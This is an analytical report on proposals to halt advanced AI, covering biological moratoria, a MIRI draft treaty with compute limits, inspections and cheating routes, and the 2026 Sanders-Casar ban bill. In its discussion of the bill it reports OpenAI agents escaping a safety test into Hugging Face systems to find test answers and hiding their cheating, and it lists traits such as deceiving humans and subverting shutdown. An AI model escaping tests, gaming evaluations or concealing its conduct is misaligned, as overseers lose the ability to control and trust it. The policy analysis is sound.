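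He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because there were much safer ways to protect the girls from the virus. His university fired him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Berg was among 18 scientists who called in 2019 for a global moratorium on making genetically edited children.

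He's experiment produced a third edited child, but nobody else is known to have produced one since. The norm therefore failed to stop one determined scientist but remained in place afterward. A few foreign scientists knew about his plans and did not report them. The public found out because the babies had been born and He wanted recognition. Someone who only wanted to sell the service discreetly might have hidden it for longer.

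### How far the analogy with AI goes

The table compares the three halts. Nobody seems to have counted the laboratories, so those entries are rough guesses.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories able to do the work | Dozens, and rising quickly | Dozens | Probably hundreds |
| Money at stake | Research grants; no products yet | Research grants; little to sell | No legal market in most rich countries, though one American start-up had raised about $30 million by 2025 |
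| Visibility of a breach | Low until someone published | High in grant applications, low in private work | Low until a birth |
| Who could punish | Colleagues, journals and funders | The US government, by withholding grants | Employers, medical regulators and criminal courts |
| Research lost | Seven months on two types of experiment, and longer on some | 21 projects at first, 11 of them for up to three years | Possible ways to prevent inherited disease, though embryo screening already prevents most of it |

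The obvious difference is that far more money is at stake in AI. A biologist who complied in 1974 gave up a paper or two, whereas an AI company that stops may lose the main use of a $35 billion data center. Berg doubted that his method would work again. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), he explains that the scientists of 1975 settled the matter before any entrenched opposition had formed, and that later disputes were often "beset with economic self-interest". He told Grace that scientists should reach an understanding with the public before companies get involved, but it is much too late for that in AI.

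Military advantage is another difference. The organizers at Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme whose scientists later made antibiotic-resistant germs, the kind of germ Berg's group had feared someone might make by accident. So even the most successful of these halts did not stop a government that wanted a weapon from developing one.

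AI research also has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria. The biologists could resume their experiments because they had agreed on what a safe one would look like, but AI researchers have no accepted test of alignment. Without one, a pause would either expire before anyone had solved the problem or have no obvious end.

Grace raises a more general doubt about partial precautions. Suppose that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. The procedures halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. The norm on gene editing could survive He Jiankui's breach because it affected three children. Someone who thinks that one superintelligence could kill everybody needs a halt that nobody breaches, and none of the biological halts shows that this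 is possible.

In other respects AI should be easier to halt. Training a frontier model requires a huge data center, whose chips inspectors could count, whereas a biologist can work with bacteria on a bench. Fewer companies can train such a model than laboratories could splice DNA. The corporate record after Asilomar is also better than a pessimist would predict, although those companies were following safety rules that let them continue their work, which is much easier than stopping.

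Grace wrote in 2015 that respected biologists had led the effort at Asilomar, while AI researchers seldom led efforts to reduce the risks of AI. That contrast is now out of date, because Bengio and Hinton, two of the most cited people in the field, have since led such efforts. She also pointed out that Asilomar dealt with experiments people were about to do, whereas most work on AI risk looked 15 years or more ahead. Fifteen years from 2015 is 2030, so that difference has nearly disappeared too.

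### Technologies that people have turned down

Grace argued more broadly in a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, that people in AI wrongly assume nobody ever turns down a valuable technology. Her counterexamples included nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. She also noted that American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, although the infection kills around half a million people a year. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, made a similar argument in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and added that people at the time often thought these technologies were inevitable.

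Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, but he says that many need much more analysis. A technology can fail for reasons other than restraint. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor. Voluntary halts also seem much rarer than Maas's total might suggest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for private groups that had limited a dangerous technology mostly without government help, and found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI. These groups were more likely to act when the field was small and the government seemed ready to intervene.

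Nuclear power is probably the best example of a lucrative technology that a country held back. In 1973 American officials expected it to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s, largely because regulation made new plants expensive. The rest of the economy kept growing. But France built reactors until they supplied most of its electricity, and China is still building them, so American reluctance didn't stop other countries from using the technology.

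These examples are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They are much weaker evidence that rival powers would give up a technology they expected to decide who dominates the world. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel. Far fewer countries have them than could build them, but every great power has them.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed much broader restraint in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He feared that these technologies could copy themselves and that small groups could misuse them without large facilities or rare materials. He had become alarmed after Ray Kurzweil told him how soon machines might surpass people. Joy was encouraged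 by America's decision to give up biological weapons. He accepted that it would be difficult to check that everyone complied, and hoped that scientists would swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Kurzweil agreed about the dangers but replied that relinquishment on that scale was hopeless. The technologies advance through thousands of small and mostly useful steps in many fields, and he thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them all. Even then, he argued, the work would go underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrow bans, for example on tiny machines that could reproduce in the wild.

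The biological halts support Kurzweil on both points. Scientists and governments enforced narrow bans through grants, reputations and ordinary courts, without a police state, but nobody has managed a ban as broad as the one Joy proposed. Whether Kurzweil's objection defeats a halt to AI depends on how broad the halt would have to be. A ban on the largest training runs would directly affect a few companies and is closer to the narrow bans he accepted. But the ban would have to cover smaller and smaller machines as methods improve, so his objection would get stronger every year.

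## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence, and whether it could be enforced

Anyone who wants to ban the largest training runs has to decide what to do when smaller machines become good enough. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, tried to solve this problem by drafting a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The researchers admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and they call their numbers guesses, but readers can use those numbers to work out whether the treaty would hold.

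### Training limits and chip registration

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into the training:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may do it without asking |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on the site must approve it in writing |
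| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

An approved run could use only methods from an official list, and the inspectors would see all the code and data. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty is much stricter than the 2023 letter, which would have allowed anything up to the scale of GPT-4. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as many operations as the treaty would permit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The treaty limits further training separately because anyone can download some of the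 large models. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they might be able to stop people from improving them much.

Inspectors can't enforce any of this unless they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared buildings where inspectors and cameras could check how the chips were being used. Training a model requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished one, so fitting slower cables would prevent training while still letting owners run finished models. If inspectors couldn't tell how a cluster was being used, the owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

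Arithmetic shows why the line is at 16 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them can do 1.6 × 10^16. But chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If 40% of the capacity does useful work, that leaves 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, the chips would take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 operations, and about five years to reach 10^24.

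Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the speed, so they get 7.3 days for a run that needs approval and two years for one that is banned outright. Either way, somebody with an unregistered cluster could easily do the first but would find the second impractical. The limit on further training, 10^23 operations, looks weaker because sixteen chips would pass it in about six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. So a person could illegally improve a downloaded model on a cluster too small to require registration.

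### Inspections, research and penalties

A country that suspects another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the United States and China both agreed, the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The obvious flaw is that either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), countries can't refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no country has ever requested one.

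In practice, the two governments would have to rely on spying, which the draft openly provides for. Each would run its own checks with satellites and other intelligence, and would promise not to obstruct the other's. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding better methods, so the treaty would also outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would ban work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered sites, because these would help people cheat. Members would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden research. Drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications would remain legal. But officials would have to decide what to forbid, and the American pathogen rules of 2026 show how easily they can include a lot of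 harmless work. The ban would also face a legal problem in the United States, where the courts have never settled whether the government may classify ideas that private citizens come up with themselves, a power it has claimed over nuclear weapons since 1946.

Each country would choose its own penalties for researchers. Scher and colleagues say these may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They would also offer incentives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center kept its nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills, and AI researchers who lost their work under the treaty could get similar help.

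Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans at first, and as a last resort cyberattacks, seizure of their chips or military strikes on their data centers. This would apply even to countries that had never signed. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed the rules.

The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine the United States bombing a data center in China, or China bombing one in the United States, so the threat of force would mainly deter weaker countries.

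### How a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which is close to the halving in required compute every eight months that Carlsmith cites. The next table shows what would happen to the treaty if this trend continued.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run from the first day | Time on 16 chips |
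|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

In less than three years, a run of 10^24 operations would do as much as the run that produced GPT-4. After a little over four years, a run small enough to need no approval would do what only a run at the limit could do at the start, though with Carlsmith's range this could take anywhere from just under three years to almost eight.

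The coalition could keep lowering the limit. In Anthony Aguirre's comparable plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency can do this. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. As the limit fell, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. If 16 chips is the right threshold in the first year, it should be about five in the second, and after two and a half years inspectors would have to look for single chips, then home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research.

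Averages may also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate in the draft. That one invention equaled nearly two years of ordinary progress, and anyone setting a limit would have had little warning.

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress may have sped up. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, partly to encourage shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on computer code that OpenAI had held back from training. Their error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about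 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A limit on training compute may not be weakening seven times as fast, because a model can also predict better when its developer uses more chips or more data. gw (2026), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and put its accumulated chips to use. That would make the jump a one-off. But it would also mean that two years of progress can arrive within a few months, which would be a problem for a treaty with a review conference only every three years.

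The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

A bigger problem is that the pretraining measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining score, though GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at capabilities directly and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, driven by reasoning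 models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The draft treaty limits training but doesn't cap the computation models use while answering, which gives reasoning models some of their ability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as an early sign that their approach could stop working if governments wait too long. They also say that once a model can do serious harm or automate AI research, inspectors will have to control how people use it as well, which would be far more invasive.

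### Ways to cheat

A large data center is hard to hide because a single H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average American home. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips from their buildings, power lines and heat. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sales records would help the search, since Nvidia designs most AI chips.

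Even so, the timetable in their appendix gives two years to find every cluster of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty itself allows 120 days. Under the worked example's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 100 chips would pass 10^24 operations in less than ten months. Scher and colleagues can tolerate a little of this because they don't expect a model of that size to be dangerous if its makers use 2025 methods, but that makes the treaty depend on methods not improving.

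A cheat could try to train a model across many small, unregistered clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips each could in theory finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 18 days, though slow connections between them would make it much slower. The draft counts any chips that work together on a task as one cluster, wherever they are, and limits how much memory an unregistered cluster may have. It also relies on the research ban to keep people from improving this kind of training. A law-abiding company would comply, but inspectors would find it much harder to catch a government that had decided not to.

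**Research with few chips** is the hardest to police. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty lets anyone own twice that much without registering, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

Scher replies that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips that somebody might notice. He adds that few people can do the work. Leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff in 2025, by the draft's estimate, and the head of one laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget. Scher lists 28 ways to check on such people and their employers, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident inspectors, software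 that screens code for forbidden methods, sting operations and polygraphs, which he concedes are unreliable.

Most researchers would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold gain that normally takes four years would take about 40, even with effort at 10%. This estimate may be too optimistic, since the researchers who continued could be the best ones, working in secret for a government with plenty of money.

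Enforcement could become harder if AI models do most of the research. The scarcity of human experts would then matter much less, and models are easy to copy and hard to find. But Scher argues that surveillance of software raises fewer legal objections than surveillance of people.

Any country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large computing clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still attack it afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but the United States or China could keep its chips, much as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

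The largest data center that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 could do 10^24 operations in about an hour. Superintelligence would presumably take far more, but if a member broke the treaty to build it, the others might still have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might delay such an attempt by a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the use of today's models and governments would be less likely to sign. They suggest that the two powers could instead agree to put kill switches in each other's clusters, but the draft treaty doesn't include this.

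### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some evidence of how well a government can keep track of them, and it is not very encouraging. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The width of that range is itself a problem, because inspectors can't verify a register of chips if they don't know the number missing to within a factor of ten. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could do a 10^24 FLOP training run in about seven hours. Carlsmith adds that chips outside government control become more capable over time as algorithms improve.

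Restrictions on sales also leave a loophole, because a company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country's data center. Scher and colleagues would let countries outside the treaty rent chips this way, but only chips that inspectors monitor, and they say members could ban such rentals if necessary.

The controls also haven't kept Chinese laboratories far behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The gap might be smaller without the controls, but they haven't stopped Chinese laboratories from advancing, which is what the MIRI treaty is supposed to do.

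The comparison is unfair to the treaty in one respect. The Chinese government has no reason to help enforce American export controls, whereas a coalition member would have promised to search its own territory. But export controls can succeed with hundreds of thousands of chips missing, because they only have to keep a rival behind. Inspectors trying to prevent superintelligence everywhere would have to find nearly all the missing chips. China is also developing its own supply of AI chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so the inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese factories as well as to the few foreign companies that now dominate production.

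### Whether China would take part

When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese government described the call as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and a foreign ministry spokesman said such talk would disrupt the global governance of AI.

That is discouraging, but it wasn't a refusal to negotiate a treaty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in his essay calling for the slowdown that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a plan to keep China behind. President Trump rejected a slowdown just as firmly, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Each government's position makes sense if it assumes the other won't stop, so these statements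 are little evidence of what either would do if it thought the other might stop.

On paper, the draft offers China a good deal. China would have the same veto as the United States, and the Americans would give up their lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. If Tegmark is right that the Communist Party fears a company building something that could overthrow it, Chinese leaders might want a ban anyway. But they would have to let American inspectors into Chinese data centers, and a government that believed Americans had invented the danger would have little reason to agree.

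Taiwan is a further complication, because most AI chips come from there and China claims the island. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

They expect the United States and China to take other steps before inspections. They recommend immediately setting up a hotline, among other measures, between officials in the two countries who deal with AI. In an incident, the officials could use it to explain that an AI system had malfunctioned and that nobody had ordered an attack. Later the governments could warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their most powerful systems. The two governments agreed in 2024 to restrict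 AI's control over nuclear weapons.

A hotline is worth having because misunderstandings between nuclear powers are dangerous, but it is weak evidence that China or the United States would accept a halt. It requires neither side to reveal a secret or switch off a chip, so even a government racing as fast as it could would want one.

### Whether a long halt needs a world police

The forecaster Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who helped write the draft) argued in 2023 that an indefinite halt would probably require something like a world government. He was unsure whether a short pause would be good or bad, but thought it could easily become a long one. He gave the example of Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Nobody can prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety might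 wait for decades. Worry about a compute overhang would be another reason not to lift the ban.

Barnett's main argument is that a great many people would sooner or later be able to afford to break the ban. He reckoned, from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million at the time, and the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban on making chips raised the price tenfold, about a decade of progress would bring it back down, and better algorithms would lower the cost of training further.

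Countries would also be tempted to let them, because advanced AI could make a country enormously rich. Barnett pointed out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though countries gain much less from those. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. The damage might outlast the ban, much as communist rule still affects how East Germans vote.

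His figure for a human-level AI happens to equal the upper limit in the MIRI draft. If he is right, somebody with good enough algorithms could eventually train one in a run the treaty permits. The run would need the inspectors' approval at first, but lowering the limit would only postpone the problem.

One answer is that Barnett assumed chips and algorithms would keep improving, whereas the treaty would ban research on both. He anticipated this and replied that stopping research on algorithms would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. The disagreement is then about how many people enforcers would have to watch. Watching a few thousand specialists might resemble the controls governments already place on nuclear secrets, but if costs fall until any competent programmer can do the work, surveillance would have to cover millions of people. The treaty could therefore work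 tolerably for some years and then either fail or become oppressive.

Scher and colleagues reply to the charge of authoritarianism by saying that the alternative is worse. They argue that on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. They would reduce the risk of abuse with narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

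This is a good reply to someone who expects developers to solve alignment, since a superintelligence that obeys its owners would give them extraordinary power. But Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve it, and if they don't, nobody would control the superintelligence. The choice would then be between a risk of tyranny and a risk of extinction. It makes sense to prefer the risk of tyranny, but that doesn't make tyranny any less likely.

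The coalition in the draft also falls short of a world government. It has no army or spy agency, national authorities enforce most of the rules, and either of the two leading members can block a decision. Yet those two could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, refuse chips to countries that stayed out, and recommend attacks on them. To Brazil or Nigeria, this might look a lot like the authority Barnett describes, except that two countries would share it.

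The analogy with tax havens is weaker than it looks. A tax haven gets rich at other countries' expense, but if the MIRI researchers are right, the people of a country that builds superintelligence will die along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would need much less pressure to comply. Barnett himself mentions long-lasting bans on human cloning and on nuclear tests above ground, and neither needed a world government. He could fairly respond that nobody expected to get rich from cloning people or testing bombs above ground.

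Barnett would accept a global police state if he thought an AI catastrophe was clearly imminent. In 2023 he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, and that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. Most of Barnett's objections wouldn't apply to a halt that really ended after five years. But Scher and colleagues want the option of a much longer one, because five years might not be enough to solve alignment.

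## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which the United States would ban superintelligence without needing a treaty. They introduced the bill on 23 September. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought from the start that it was unlikely to pass, since Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

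### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

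The sponsors added a list of warning signs, which they call "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, so that a system can be stopped before it meets the second definition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), there are six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The ban would cover systems that a company uses only in-house. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is presumably the ability to subvert a shutdown command, which the progressive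 news site Common Dreams says the bill would prohibit.

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, which is about half of what was used to train GPT-4 and ten times the upper limit in the MIRI treaty. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before each release. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors also want what MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, calls a "corporate death penalty". The term usually means dissolving the company.

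The pause would end when officials were ready, whether or not anyone had made progress on alignment, so the bill leaves open the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question about what a pause is for. The pause could also last a while. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it didn't open until a year later and had no director until January 2012. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

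### The 2025 statement and the polls

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, had already called for a ban. More than 100,000 people signed it, among them Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The prohibition it called for could end once scientists agreed on safety and the public approved, but the Act has no such condition for ending its ban. The Act also covers less capable AI than the statement does, since the statement's preamble describes AI that would significantly outperform *all* humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks.

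Polls show broad support for caution. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the statement, and 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. But a campaigning organisation paid for this poll, and the 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing.

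Gallup ran a larger survey that spring for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants to keep America ahead in AI and had no obvious reason to hope for a cautious answer. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. They preferred the first option by 80% to 9%. Neither poll included questions about prison sentences or about stopping while China continued, so the results are good evidence that Americans want rules but fairly weak evidence that they want this bill.

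### Whether a court could apply the definitions

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the full text, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's models arguably do that already. The later version is narrower because a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks, but a judge would still have to know which humans to compare it with. A model that beats the average adult at most office work may lose to the best specialist at nearly all of it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as one task.

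The precursor traits are supposed to be easier to recognise. Reason argues that a ban based on them would outlaw AI that laboratories already have, and the sponsors more or less said so when they wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

Anthropic's models are a good test of the research trait. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they were completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. METR estimated in November that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. Reason allows that people could debate whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.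 A court could easily find that these models have the trait and that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does no AI research, doesn't. Simple programs that pick the settings for a training run are harder to classify, because researchers have used them for years and they do automate a small part of AI research.

The weapons trait gives almost the opposite result. In 2022 scientists at a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, changed their drug-discovery program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. This program could plainly help someone design a chemical weapon, though nobody thinks it might turn into a superintelligence. A frontier model is harder to judge because its developer trains it to refuse such requests, and the court would have to decide whether "capacity"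 includes what the model could do if somebody removed that training. Experts could at least measure the model's effect by comparing people who use it with people who have only a search engine.

A court would struggle most with deception. In the security breach that led OpenAI to pause its training, more than a thousand of its agents broke out of a safety test and into the systems of Hugging Face to find the test answers. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Most people would call that deceiving humans. But Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, also bluffs, and any chatbot can write a false sentence if a novelist asks for one. Courts usually distinguish deception from error by intent, and they have no settled way to determine what software intended.

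Reason also notes that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. American courts dislike criminal laws this open-ended. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law because it was unclear which crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. Lawyers for the drug company might argue that the weapons trait matters only in a system that could lead to superintelligence. That reading would protect the company, but prosecutors would then have to prove what leads to superintelligence, which researchers don't know. The bill would also punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an executive who guessed wrong could go to prison.

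If existing frontier models have the traits covered by the precursor ban, then taken literally, the ban would make possessing them illegal from the first day. The pause would add little, and the new department would have few legal systems to approve. Casar probably doesn't intend this, since he told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

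Better drafting could fix much of the problem. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, also defines superintelligence, but it requires a system to work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed humans across most tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. AlphaFold, the drug program and Pluribus would all fall outside that definition, while a frontier model might meet it.

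Reason's broader complaint, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is less persuasive. It is a crime for an American to keep smallpox virus at home even if nobody catches it. Legislators ban things before they cause harm when the first accident could be enormous, and the two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is such a case.

### A ban in one country

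Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter and asked the Senate for an AI agency that year, opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for several years, but thinks a permanent and unilateral ban goes too far. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump made a simpler version of that argument the same week, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

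The ban could set American companies back considerably. If the nearest Chinese developer is about six months behind, as the MIRI researchers estimated in 2025, a pause of a year or two would eliminate the American lead. Some research would also move abroad, since researchers can relocate more easily than data centers and other governments would welcome them. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on them. Supporters can argue that a country that has already stopped is more believable when it asks others to stop, though it also has less to offer in return.

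Another objection is that the act could restrict free expression. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can still regulate what software does, so a limit on enormous training runs would probably survive a legal challenge. A ban on possessing or funding a system is legally riskier because it could apply to a student who keeps a downloaded model on a laptop or to a foundation that pays for her research.

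Sanders replies that when you are racing toward a cliff, you "hit the brakes". He thinks it is irresponsible to let companies advance their products when their own leaders admit they are losing control. Casar said that companies in no other industry set safety commitments according to their own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees agree with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe.

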